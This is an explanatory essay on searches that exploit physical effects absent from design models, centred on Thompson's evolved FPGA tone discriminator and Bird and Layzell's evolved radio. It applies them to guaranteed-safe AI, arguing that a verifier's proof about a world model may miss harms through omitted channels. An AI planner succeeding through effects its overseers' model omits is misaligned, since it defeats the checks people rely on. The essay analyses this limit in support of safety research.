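# Optimizers that use physical effects missing from the design model

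## Design models, missing variables and safety proofs

An optimizer is any procedure that searches many candidate designs or plans for one that scores well. Engineers usually judge the candidates using a design model, which is a simplified description of a system that predicts its behaviour from a fixed list of variables and interactions. Occasionally an optimizer finds a candidate that works through a physical effect missing from the design model. Two well-known cases come from electronics. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) reports an automatically evolved circuit that tells two audio tones apart with the help of components that have no wired path to its output. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits evolved to oscillate, some of which instead amplified radio signals from nearby computers.

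These results also matter for AI safety. Some researchers in that field propose to let a powerful AI system act only after its actions have been proven safe, and any such proof is about a model of the world. If a search can succeed by using physics missing from its designers' model, a proof about a model may not guarantee that the actions are safe in the real world.

Digital logic is a design model that works so well that people forget it is one. In this model, a logic gate takes inputs of 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. A physical gate is a small group of transistors that acts as a very high-gain amplifier, so a slight change in the input voltage drives the output nearly all the way up or down. Thompson explains that the transistors are usually in one of two saturated states, which engineers read as 0 and 1. The gate passes through a continuous range of voltages between these states every time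 it switches.

The reduction to 0 and 1 holds only if the designer follows certain rules, the most important of which concerns feedback. Where a gate's output can travel back to its own input, the designer makes the loop update only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock, so that every gate settles before its inputs change again. If a designer instead connects the output of an inverter (the gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) straight back to its input, the logic model gives the equation x = NOT x, which no value of x satisfies. In the physical circuit, the voltage settles between the two levels or swings back and forth.

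Designers accept such rules because without them, in Thompson's account, they would have to consider coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon at every stage of the work. Instead, they divide a circuit into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat the process one level up. The logic model is accurate partly because engineers build only the circuits for which it is accurate. This also helps anyone who wants to prove things about software. *Towards Verification of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) points out that synchronous digital hardware lets a verifier ignore variations in temperature and supply voltage, but that this convenience is lost when the system involves physical surroundings or people, as with a self-driving car in a city.

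### Three kinds of model fault

Different errors in a model need different remedies. For example, a model of a gas heater in a small flat might include only one variable, the room temperature, and one action, setting the burner.

The model may contain a wrong parameter, such as a burner output of 5 kilowatts when the true figure is 4.5. To allow for such errors, control engineers replace the number with an interval. In his lecture notes on robust control, Schuster (2020) writes an uncertain parameter as α = ᾱ(1 + rΔ), where ᾱ is the middle of the interval, r its relative half-width and Δ any number from −1 to 1. A controller that works for every permitted Δ also works for the true value, provided the interval contains it.

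The model may also include every variable it needs but relate them with a wrong equation. For example, it might treat heat loss as proportional to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature when the real loss rises faster than that. Adjusting a constant will not fully correct the error, but enough temperature readings would reveal it.

Finding a mistake can take many samples if it shows only in rare situations. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) calculates the chance of missing such a mistake in game models that language models write as code. If each independent sample has probability r of bringing a certain rule into play, then N samples all miss the rule with probability (1 − r)^N. For a rule that matters in one sample out of a hundred, 100 samples miss it 37 per cent of the time, and 500 samples less than 1 per cent. When every sample misses the rule, a model that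 lacks it passes its checks, and no learner can recover the rule from those samples alone. In the one-dimensional tests of a sequel on continuous systems, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), one of three families of language model wrote down the exact missing rule after a handful of examples that crossed the relevant boundary. Faults of this kind can be dangerous and hard to notice, but data about the variables the model already lists can correct them.

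The remaining fault is an omitted channel, a real causal path that corresponds to no variable or interaction in the model. For example, a badly adjusted burner gives off carbon monoxide, but the heater model has no variable for it, and refining the temperature equation will not add one. Philosophers and AI researchers call the kinds of things and variables a model can represent its ontology, and carbon monoxide is outside the heater model's.

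In safety engineering, Damodaran and Rowe (2019) draw a similar distinction between incorrect and incomplete models. Their paper, *Limitations on Observability of Effects in Cyber-Physical Systems*, deals with the "process model" that a controller keeps of whatever it controls, such as a model in which a lift is either running or stopped. They show that an incomplete model leads to disagreement between the controller's record and the actual state of the process, though disagreement can also arise with a complete and correct model, for example when an attacker tampers with the signals. Schuster's notes include a class of uncertainty for missing dynamics, which engineers may have neglected on purpose or failed to understand, and he writes that "Any model of a real system will contain this source of uncertainty."

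If every model is incomplete, then incompleteness alone is no criticism. Some notation helps to say when it matters. Write the full state of the world as a pair (m, h), where m is everything the model tracks and h is everything it does not. Let a be the action and let a prime mark the value at the next moment. The model consists of one equation:

m′ = f(m, a)

In reality there are two:

m′ = F(m, h, a)

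h′ = G(m, h, a)

Changing a number in f corrects a wrong parameter, and replacing f with a different function of m and a corrects a wrong equation. When h influences m, no function of m and a is correct, because the same m and a can lead to different results depending on h. An engineer who has never thought of h will probably mistake these differences for noise.

Omitting h can then do harm in two ways. In the first, h feeds back into m. For example, soot collects in the burner as it runs (described by G), which weakens the flame and leaves the room colder than f predicts (described by F). This loop gives the system a memory that the model lacks. An action today changes h, which changes m a week later, and no value of m in between shows the connection.

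The other route needs no feedback, because h itself is harmful. Carbon monoxide hardly affects a thermometer, so the temperature may follow f to within a tenth of a degree all winter even if the occupants die. Perfect prediction of m is therefore no evidence of safety, which makes this the worse case for anyone who validates a model by comparing its forecasts with measurements. A related problem arises with learned world models, which AI systems use to predict the results of their actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that the system needs to choose between safe actions.

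Most omissions do neither kind of damage. Leaving out h is harmless when F has the same value as f for every value of h that actually arises and h includes nothing that anyone cares about. The heater's colour, for example, meets both conditions.

### Evolutionary search

Training and habit keep human designers inside the region where the design model holds, but an automated search can leave that region unless someone builds in a constraint. The searches in the electronics experiments were evolutionary, meaning they imitated breeding. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) describes the usual loop. A string of bits encodes how the components of a candidate circuit are connected and what each one does. The program starts with a population of random strings and scores each with a fitness function, which measures how well the circuit performs the task. Strings with better scores leave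 more offspring, which differ from their parents through mutation (random changes to a few bits) and often through mixing two parents' strings. The program scores the new generation, breeds from it, and repeats the process until a candidate is good enough.

Thompson's population held 50 strings of 1,800 bits. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with the top string expected to leave twice as many offspring as the middle one. On average, 2.7 bits per string mutated. Nothing in this procedure refers to how a circuit works, so a rule of good design affects the search only if the experimenter writes it into the encoding or the score.

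Layzell distinguishes two sources for a candidate's score, using terms from de Garis (1993). In extrinsic evolution, the program scores every candidate in a computer simulation, and the experimenter builds only the winner. In intrinsic evolution, the program sets up every candidate on real hardware and measures what it does. In the notation above, extrinsic evolution ranks candidates by f, while intrinsic evolution ranks them by F and G.

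Therefore, only an intrinsic search can reward a candidate for using h. Layzell lists some of the effects such a search can use, including differences in how long signals take to pass through gates, the closeness of two components, and fluctuations on the power lines. Bird and Layzell argue that in a simulation, the experimenter limits the possible interactions between a device and its surroundings. The experimenter has to specify how each outside influence changes the device, and includes only those that seem relevant to keep the computation manageable. Tests on real hardware don't require the experimenter to list these influences.

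Extrinsic evolution can reward a candidate for behaviour that f permits but the real components do not. Standard circuit simulators assume conventional transistor arrangements, and Layzell warns that a circuit that departs from them in simulation is unlikely to work when built.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

The proposal in AI safety also depends on a model, and that model must meet higher demands than a circuit designer would place on it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want dangerous AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power stations. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence, because testers may miss serious faults. They cite ChatGPT, which evaluators examined for several months, yet users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release.

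Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states, in the world model's variables, which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI system's output meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The AI system, here the planner, proposes a course of action, which is carried out only if the verifier approves it. This approach is appealing because nobody has to understand or trust the planner, since the guarantee comes from checking what it proposes.

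For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of driving rules. The world model would cover the other parts of the car, the surrounding traffic, the road, the weather and the people involved. Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to come partly from experts and partly from machine learning, and they grade them on a scale. An opaque learned simulator is near the bottom. Causal models that human specialists have fully audited rank higher, and models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law rank higher still.

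Formally, their world model takes a state from a set S and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Returning a set lets the model represent ignorance. If nobody knows how a pedestrian will behave, the model can include many possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them. But all of these distributions are over the same S, so the model can represent any amount of uncertainty about the value of m and still leave out h.

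Definition 3.1 of the paper lists the requirements for a guaranteed-safe system. The specification must encode the risks that society is willing to accept, and the verifier must give a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model. Omitted channels threaten the third criterion, which requires the world model to include all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. If feasible, the model must also overapproximate these effects conservatively, allowing for more than can really happen.

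The paper also says, without contradiction, that the world model need not be "complete". A model for a self-driving car can leave out the colour of the seats, for example. But somebody has to decide which omissions are irrelevant, and relevance depends on F and G, while the verifier has only f. It would issue the same certificate whether or not a dangerous h existed, so people must establish the third criterion by some other means before the certificate can support any claim about the world.

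Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their world models will be imperfect and suggest allowing for error in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a plan proved safe in the model should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a plan of 1,000 steps with ε at one in 10,000, that is about 90 per cent. However, ε is hard to estimate. An engineer can use past errors in predicting m, but those errors don't measure harm that stays in h, and they may be a poor guide to plans unlike earlier ones.

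They also recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup when observations contradict the model. In the flat with the gas heater, monitoring would catch the soot but miss the carbon monoxide, unless someone had already thought of carbon monoxide and installed a detector.

Their most general reply is that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the real world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right, and it is an argument against going back to testing alone because of omitted channels. But writing down known assumptions does not reveal the ones everyone has overlooked.

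Suppose a verifier has correctly proved that a plan keeps m within acceptable limits under f, but some of the plan's real effects occur through h. Does any of the guarantee still hold, and if so, how could anyone work out how much?

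## Thompson's evolved tone discriminator

Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted to see what a search would build if it could use everything a chip physically does, without having to follow the rules of circuit design. The task was to tell two tones apart using a circuit with one input and one output. The input was a square wave, a voltage that jumps between low and high, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz (1,000 or 10,000 cycles a second). The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other.

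### The chip and the task

Thompson used a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). Users set the circuit on such a chip by loading a string of bits into its memory. The XC6216 has 4,096 cells in a square grid, and Thompson let the search use a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell contains a function unit, which computes a logical function such as AND or OR from the signals of the four neighbouring cells. The cell sends out either this result or a signal from another side on each of its four sides. It can therefore carry signals between its neighbours while its function unit computes something else.

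Eighteen bits configure each cell, so a candidate string for all 100 cells has 1,800 bits. All the connections inside the chip run in one direction, so no string can connect two outputs and damage the chip. This let Thompson load any string without checking it first.

The task is trivial for a circuit with a clock, which can count the ticks between one rise of the wave and the next. It is also easy with a resistor and a capacitor, because the charge on the capacitor shows how much time has passed. Thompson's circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell passes a signal on in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so a signal that went once through all 100 cells would come out within half a microsecond. The 10 kHz wave stays high for 50 microseconds at a time and the 1 kHz wave for 500. The search therefore had to make a slow timer out of very fast parts, and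 Thompson reports that many people thought this was impossible.

### How the candidates earned their scores

For each trial, a desktop computer reset the chip, loaded a candidate's 1,800 bits and played ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in a random order and without gaps. During each burst an analogue integrator, a small circuit that adds up a voltage over time, measured the output. The score compared the two sets of readings:

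fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

A candidate scored well if its average output voltage differed greatly between the tones. The vertical bars discard the sign of the difference, so a circuit could go high for either tone. The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal, and Thompson adjusted them by experiment until a circuit that copied its input to its output scored zero. When he set both to 1, slight differences in how the integrator measured the two square waves gave such circuits a small score, and the search got stuck on them.

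An earlier version of the score failed for a different reason. Like the digital design model, it recorded only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and logical 1. According to Thompson, the search needs a path of very small improvements, and the score has to register them. Scoring the continuous voltage, which the digital model leaves out, gave the search enough information.

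The search ran for 5,000 generations of 50 candidates each, or about 250,000 trials. At five seconds each, the trials take a little over two weeks, which agrees with Thompson's figure of two to three weeks for the whole run. The search tested only a tiny fraction of the possible 1,800-bit strings, the number of which has 542 digits.

### Five thousand generations

None of the 50 random circuits in the first generation could do any part of the task. The best one kept its output at 5 volts whatever the input and scored slightly above zero only because of measurement noise.

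By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input to its output. Thompson's oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time, showed a blur along the top of each wave. The blur was a ripple faster than the chip's gates can switch between 0 and 1, and it kept the output fluctuating slightly below the normal high voltage. The circuit was not yet useful, but it was already doing something the digital model cannot describe.

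The first real progress appeared by generation 650. The output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, apart from occasional dips, but still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,100, the output for 1 kHz was almost perfectly steady. A copied square wave averages about 2.5 volts because it is high half the time, so this circuit had reached about half of the largest possible difference between the average outputs for the two tones.

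The search then moved away from this tidy partial solution. At generation 1,400 the best circuit's output was mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with very odd waveforms in both cases. The waveforms at generation 2,550 would, in Thompson's words, "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800 the output had reversed to low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, and the only remaining fault was a rapid flicker during the 10 kHz tone. By generation 3,500 the oscilloscope showed the desired behaviour except for rare spikes, which disappeared at around generation 4,100. Another thousand generations made no visible difference, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. When he switched the input from one tone to the other, its output changed cleanly, with no delay he could see.

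He also tested the circuit on frequencies not used in the scoring. At the temperature of the original run, the output was a steady 5 volts for every frequency tested above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. In between, it flickered, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. The circuit therefore tolerated wide variation in both tones rather than responding only to two exact frequencies.

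### The clamping test

Thompson next tried to find out which of the 100 cells affected the output. He began with the circuit diagram, tracing every path of wires and function units that could lead to the output. When a unit's logical function ignored one of its inputs, he still counted that input as a possible influence, because nobody knew exactly how the units behave in loops without a clock. Even with these inputs counted, only about half the cells had any path to the output.

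The next experiment was on the chip itself. A program chose a cell at random and clamped it, fixing the output of its function unit at a constant 0 or 1, also chosen at random. The program then measured the circuit's fitness. If fitness had fallen, it removed the clamp. Otherwise, it left the clamp in place and went on to another cell. By repeating this, the program found the largest set of cells that could all be clamped at once without lowering the circuit's fitness.

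The program used longer trials than the original search to measure very small losses in performance, but some cells in the top left corner had too little influence for even these trials to detect. Clamping all of these cells caused a quite noticeable loss, although clamping any one of them made no measurable difference. Thompson judged these cells by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes to see whether a new clamp had introduced a rare spike.

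Thompson concluded that the circuit used only 32 cells to tell the tones apart. Some of the cells he could not clamp without making the circuit perform worse had no path to the output, and he shaded these grey in his diagram. According to the diagram, what a grey cell's function unit does should not affect the result, but on the chip it did.

The effect of clamping varied greatly between grey cells. Clamping one in the top left corner only added a few unwanted pulses to the output or slightly delayed the output's change when the tone changed. Clamping the function unit of the grey cell at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit. None of the cell's neighbours used the result of that function unit, which Thompson described by writing "it doesn't go anywhere", but two active connections of the main circuit ran through the cell.

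In the original paper, Thompson could only guess at the cause. He thought that the grey cells probably influenced the components right next to them. He suggested that this influence might travel through the cells' power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing voltage or current in one conductor disturbs another nearby.

### The popular version

Many people know this experiment from a more dramatic account. *On the Origin of Circuits*, a popular article published by Damn Interesting in 2007, says the circuit used 37 cells, five of which were disconnected from the rest. It says the chip could no longer tell the tones apart when Thompson disabled any one of the five, and gives magnetic flux as the most likely explanation.

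This account is wrong on several points. Thompson counted 32 cells. Clamping most of the grey cells did slight harm, such as a few stray pulses, but the circuit could still tell the tones apart. Only the bottom right cell was close to essential, and it also carried two of the main circuit's signals. Thompson offered electromagnetic coupling as one of two guesses and did not choose between them.

The exaggeration matters because it misleads readers about where the circuit measures time. If losing any disconnected cell stopped the circuit from working, it would presumably use those cells to measure time. Later work on the circuit found that the grey cells only adjust the timing of a few signals. A much stranger effect elsewhere measures the length of the tones.

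### A circuit that is inactive while it measures

Thompson and Layzell published that later analysis of the final circuit in 1999. They started with the deliberate simplification that every cell is a logic gate, as the chip's manufacturer intended. This let them draw the evolved circuit as an ordinary logic diagram, which they divided into three parts called A, B and C.

Parts A and B contain feedback loops, for which the digital model is unreliable. However, many of their gates have an output that a single input can determine. An AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0, and an OR gate with a 1 on one input outputs 1, regardless of the other input. Whenever the circuit's input is high, a cascade of such gates breaks every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, every gate in those two parts settles at a fixed value and stays there until the input goes low.

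The main component of part C is a switch that selects one of two signals. While part B is static, the switch selects its own output, which returns to it unchanged after about 9 nanoseconds. Such a loop normally holds its current value, like a one-bit memory. The output of the whole circuit comes from this loop.

Thompson and Layzell then watched the output while feeding in test signals, and found that it changed only when the input fell from high to low. The circuit also responded correctly to a single pulse, without a repeating tone. After a 50-microsecond pulse (the high half of a 10 kHz cycle), the output went high or stayed high. After a 500-microsecond pulse (the high half of a 1 kHz cycle), it went low or stayed low. The circuit responded less than 200 nanoseconds after the pulse ended, sometimes with a brief oscillation. The length of the low periods made no difference as long as the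 input was low for at least 200 nanoseconds before and after the pulse.

So the circuit works by measuring how long its input stays high. This also explains the earlier tests with other frequencies. A 4.5 kHz wave stays high for about 110 microseconds at a time and a 1.6 kHz wave for about 310, so the circuit treats pulses shorter than about 110 microseconds as short and pulses longer than about 310 as long.

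The circuit seems to do nothing while it measures the length of a pulse. Everything in A and B is fixed within 20 nanoseconds of the start of the pulse, and C holds a constant value. According to the logic diagram, the circuit is in the same state after 50 microseconds as after 500. Yet 200 nanoseconds after the pulse ends, the output depends on whether it lasted 50 or 500 microseconds.

In the notation of the previous section, let m be the logic values of all the cells and let a be the fall of the input from 1 to 0. If the output had the same value before both pulses, m and a are the same at the end of the short pulse as at the end of the long one. But m′ is different, so some h that the logic diagram does not include must have stored the length of the pulse.

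### Looking for hidden activity

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe. They tested in several ways whether the circuit was active during the pulse and they had missed the activity.

Gates of this type use most of their power when their voltages change, so activity should raise the chip's power consumption. During the pulse, consumption returned to its resting level. The researchers also routed internal signals to the chip's pins, one at a time, to observe them directly. The extra wiring sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it from working, but they were able to observe at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was distinguishing pulses correctly. They never saw any activity during a pulse.

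Spikes too short to reach an external pin might still have been circulating in the loops. To check, the researchers used two spare cells on the chip to build a detector that would flip if such a spike passed. They expected any spike strong enough to keep circulating for tens of microseconds to trigger it, but it detected none.

They also simulated the circuit digitally in PSPICE, a standard program for predicting how circuits behave, and extensively varied the time delays and parasitic capacitances (the unintended ability of parts of the hardware to store charge). The simulated circuit settled as quickly as the real one at the start of a pulse, but it never distinguished long pulses from short ones.

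Finally, they built the circuit out of separate chips, copying how the FPGA makes its gates from smaller switches and matching the relative delays. This version also failed, again showing no activity during a pulse.

These failures indicate that the circuit relied on some feature of the way Xilinx had laid out its silicon, and that two specialists who were looking for that feature could not reproduce it. They do not imply that the circuit used unknown laws of physics, because a simulation contains only the components that somebody puts into it, and a rebuild from separate parts copies only the features that somebody thinks worth copying. A search that scored its candidates with the same simulation would have rejected this circuit.

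### The mutation that left no trace in the diagram

Thompson and Layzell found the best clue in the first circuit of the run that had responded to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse and, after it ended, oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. The oscillation was stable and lasted a long time.

Thompson and Layzell compared this circuit with its immediate ancestor, which always oscillated at the lower frequency and so could not tell the pulses apart. The strings encoding the two circuits differed in a few details, such as the source of an input that a cell's function did not use, but the logic diagrams they drew for the two circuits were identical.

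This is, I think, the most telling result of the whole investigation, and popular accounts tend to leave it out.

An engineer judging designs by the logic diagram would have considered the two circuits identical. But only one could detect the length of a pulse, and the search could distinguish them only because it scored the chip's behavior.

The comparison also counts against circulating spikes, since the mutation had not altered how the chip implemented any of the loops.

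### How the final circuit reaches its answer

The final circuit still contains a version of its ancestor's oscillation. When the input falls, part A leaves its fixed state and starts to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the length of the pulse that just ended. The two patterns differ within the first 100 nanoseconds. Parts B and C turn this difference into a steady high or low output, and the loop in C holds that output while the rest of the circuit keeps oscillating.

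Thompson and Layzell understood this half of the mechanism well enough to reproduce it in simulation. If part A starts in the right state, an engineer can follow how parts B and C complete the task.

The simulation also explained why the grey cells matter. The signals from A to B and C have to arrive at the right moments, and all the grey cells are on or next to these signals' paths. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays on those paths in the simulation, the results resembled the effects of interfering with the grey cells on the chip. So a grey cell matters because it slightly speeds up or slows down a signal passing nearby. The simulation did not show how the cell physically does this, and both of Thompson's original guesses remain possible. But the explanation accounts for the clamping results, in which most grey cells made only a small difference.

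What nobody could explain was how the length of the pulse sets the starting state of part A. Thompson and Layzell ruled out the following:

- activity in the circuit during the pulse, including short spikes and beat frequencies (slow patterns that arise when two fast oscillations are slightly out of step);
- metastability, where a storage element hovers for a while between its two stable values;
- the warming and cooling of the chip through its own use of power.

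They guessed that some unknown parasitic capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. A voltage somewhere on the chip would drift while the input is high, but never far enough to change any logic value. It would drift further in 500 microseconds than in 50, and when the loops in part A started up again, this small difference would determine which of the two patterns they fell into. The guess fits the odd mutation quite well, because moving an unused input changes which pieces of metal are attached to which signal, and that could alter a stray capacitance without altering the logic.

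On the other hand, the simulation had included parasitic capacitances, and no setting of them reproduced the circuit's behavior. The model may have omitted a capacitance that mattered. Thompson and Layzell said they could not be sure, and the core of the timing mechanism remained unidentified.

The circuit therefore relied on two effects that the digital model omits. One is the influence of the grey cells, which is an interaction between things the model already includes. Once the researchers knew to look at delays, they could imitate this effect in simulation. The other is the memory of the pulse, a variable missing from the model. The researchers could prove that it existed and describe roughly what it did, but they could not identify it.

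### Repeating the experiment

The question soon became harder to settle because Xilinx stopped making the chip. As Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) explain in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Xilinx had published what every configuration bit of the XC6200 series did, so a search could alter the bits directly. Manufacturers later kept these formats secret, for reasons of cost and security, and research of this kind largely stopped. Other writers had blamed the difficulty of evolving larger circuits and the slowness of the trials, but Whitley and colleagues thought the loss of the chip mattered more.

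The work became possible again after outsiders reverse-engineered the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley and colleagues used it to evolve circuits without a clock, including an oscillator that had to produce a set number of pulses per second. The search reached the target after about 75 generations. The final circuit's output stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals, and its frequency later wandered by as much as 100 Hz. The score counted only how many times the voltage rose past a threshold in one second, so it did not reward regular timing.

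Their attempt at the tone discriminator was still under way in 2021. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported success on an iCE40, with a set-up that can load over 130 times more configurations per second than previous approaches.

This is good evidence that Thompson's result was not a fluke of one chip or one run, but it is not evidence about the unexplained timing effect, because every run of the search produces a different circuit. Somebody would have to repeat the 1999 measurements on a new discriminator to learn whether it also stores the length of a pulse in some invisible way.

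### What the analysis could still assure

Thompson and Layzell analyzed the circuit to find out whether an engineer could use one like it without fully understanding it, and in particular whether it would keep working.

They separated two worries about this. One is that conditions change, because chips warm up, age and pick up noise. The other is that the circuit's own dynamics may change its behavior, since even a simple system with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly switch to a different mode with no outside cause. A search that tests each candidate for five seconds cannot detect this, and could easily return such a circuit as its best result.

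The logic diagram gave Thompson and Layzell a strong argument against the second worry, that faults might build up over hours or days. Every time the input goes high, the loops in A and B break and the circuit settles into a fixed logic state. With a 1 kHz tone this happens a thousand times a second, and each pulse erases any odd pattern the oscillations might have drifted into. Since this leaves little opportunity for faults to build up, they concluded that long-term faults of this kind were highly unlikely.

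This conclusion is surprising for a circuit whose central mechanism is unknown. It seems mostly right, but the argument for it has a gap. The argument shows that each pulse resets the logic values, but the circuit works only because something other than the logic values persists from the start of the pulse to the end, and the reset cannot be what clears it. If a little of it were left over after each pulse, it could accumulate, and the logic diagram would not show the buildup.

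In experiments, the circuit responded correctly to single pulses even when the input had been low for as little as 200 nanoseconds beforehand. This suggests that little carries over from earlier input, which makes the problem less of a concern. But the result was observed in trials on one chip and does not follow from the circuit's logic.

The circuit's frequency limits shifted with the chip's temperature, and its performance dropped on another chip of the same model. Resetting does not fix either problem.

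For critical uses, Thompson and Layzell suggested putting a complex evolved circuit inside a simpler system that detects failures and resets the circuit to a safe state. Engineers could perhaps verify the simpler system formally, even if they didn't fully understand the evolved circuit. The idea suits a tone discriminator well because every failure its user cares about appears at a single output pin, so an engineer knows where to put the detector.

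## Evolved oscillators that amplified radio signals

Thompson and Layzell struggled to explain the tone discriminator partly because they could not probe the inside of the chip. Layzell had by then built a circuit board, which he called the evolvable motherboard, that lets a search wire together ordinary separate components such as transistors. He says its main purpose is to make every point of an evolved circuit accessible to measuring instruments.

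The board is a triangular grid of about 1,500 electronic switches, enough to connect the plugged-in components in every possible combination. In the simplest encoding, each bit of a candidate's string opens or closes one switch. A computer can set all the switches in less than a thousandth of a second and then measure what the circuit does.

A circuit diagram shows a closed switch as a plain wire and an open one as a gap, but the real switches are semiconductor devices. When closed, each has a resistance of at least 50 ohms, along with slight capacitance and inductance. Layzell expected that evolved circuits might use these properties, and planned to check by rebuilding the circuits with resistors in place of the switches.

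### A NOT gate that needed the oscilloscope

One of the first tasks was to evolve a NOT gate, or inverter, from two transistors. The computer applied 100 high and low inputs in random order and scored each candidate circuit by how much higher its output was for low inputs than for high ones. The search made almost no progress for about 2,000 generations. It then found a circuit that scored consistently above zero, and some 50 generations later it found one that scored about 95 per cent of the maximum.

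This circuit's diagram showed no connection to the 0-volt line of the power supply, so the circuit should not have worked. It was actually connected through the oscilloscope that Layzell was using to watch the output. An oscilloscope has a very high resistance, here 10 million ohms, so that it draws almost no current from the circuit under test, and engineers can usually leave it off the diagram. But the evolved circuit needed that tiny current, and it stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope.

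This omission was easy to fix once someone noticed it. Bird and Layzell report that the circuit also worked in a simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a resistance. The circuit did not rely on quirks of particular transistors, since it scored almost the same when Layzell replaced them with others. In a later run with ten transistors, the search found a NOT gate that did not need the oscilloscope.

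### Oscillators without capacitors

Layzell then tried a harder task, making a 25 kHz oscillator from ten bipolar transistors, a common type of amplifying component, with no capacitors. An oscillator generates a repeating signal of its own. In a conventional design, a capacitor discharging through a resistor sets the frequency. Lower frequencies need larger resistor or capacitor values, and large capacitors are difficult to make on a chip, so manufacturers usually add them outside it, which costs more. The tone discriminator was evidence that parasitic effects might provide the delay that normally comes from the capacitor and resistor.

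A loop of digital gates is likely to oscillate even unintentionally, but a network of transistors oscillates only if the voltages within it have precise values, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance. Layzell confirmed this in preliminary runs that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of an oscillation. To give the search a starting point, he decided to reward any output amplitude, even from noise.

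For each trial, the computer set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle, and took 20 samples at intervals of a tenth of a millisecond. The score was:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

Here a is the average amplitude of the output and f its average frequency, while f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among the 20 samples. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target and shrinks as f moves away from it. The ratio f_min / f_max is 1 for a steady frequency and smaller for one that varies. The constant k comes from the measuring device, which converted frequency to a voltage and gave 3 volts at 25 kHz. A steady signal at 25 kHz would therefore add 3 points to the amplitude, and one that varied between 20 and 25 kHz with an average of 22.5 kHz would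 add about 2.2.

The 60 Hz limit excludes hum from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz and easily leaks into sensitive circuits. Without the limit, a candidate could have earned frequency points by passing on that hum. So the experimenters had already considered outside signals and excluded the one they expected.

The search succeeded in 10 of 20 runs, producing circuits that oscillated within 1 per cent of 25 kHz with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency.

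Bird and Layzell could not say exactly how these circuits worked. Thompson had earlier evolved a 4 kHz oscillator in simulation that got its slow rhythm from a beat frequency. They report that probing a typical circuit from the new runs ruled out this mechanism. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30 per cent. A simulation of the circuit did not oscillate, even with all the parasitic capacitance Bird and Layzell expected to find.

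The result of swapping transistors isn't by itself evidence of a physical effect missing from the design model, because transistors of the same type vary a great deal. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, whose gain (the factor by which it amplifies a current) ranges from 200 to 800, although most simulators assume 350. Conventional designers build amplifiers that need only a certain minimum gain, which takes about four times as many external components. The score used to evolve the oscillators didn't reward tolerance of this variation. *Evolution in Materio* describes a milder case, in which an oscillator that Huelsbergen and colleagues had evolved on a programmable chip ran at a slightly different frequency on another chip.

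The failed simulation is better evidence that the model lacked something, but it isn't conclusive either. If oscillation depends on precise voltages, a simulation that included every relevant variable might still fail because its transistor values were slightly wrong. Bird and Layzell thought the switches almost certainly played an important part. Although the board was built for easy measurement, they could probe the connections on either side of a switch but not the circuitry around it inside its package.

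### The evolved radio

Using an oscilloscope, the researchers found that some other high-scoring circuits were not oscillating stably. Their outputs were only about 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory.

A receiver of this kind needs an aerial, which is a length of metal in which passing radio waves produce a tiny voltage. It also needs an input that draws almost no current, or the voltage will drain away before the circuit can amplify it. The copper tracks printed on the motherboard served as the aerial and were connected to an open switch. The switch had an impedance (resistance to alternating as well as steady current) of at least 100 MΩ, ten times that of the oscilloscope in the earlier experiment. A circuit diagram would show no input there, because an open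 switch counts as a break in the circuit.

Bird and Layzell found further evidence of the high impedance when they brought a hand close to the board. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose as the hand approached and stayed high while the hand was there. The voltage fell if they earthed the person. The circuits were responding to electric charge on the person's body.

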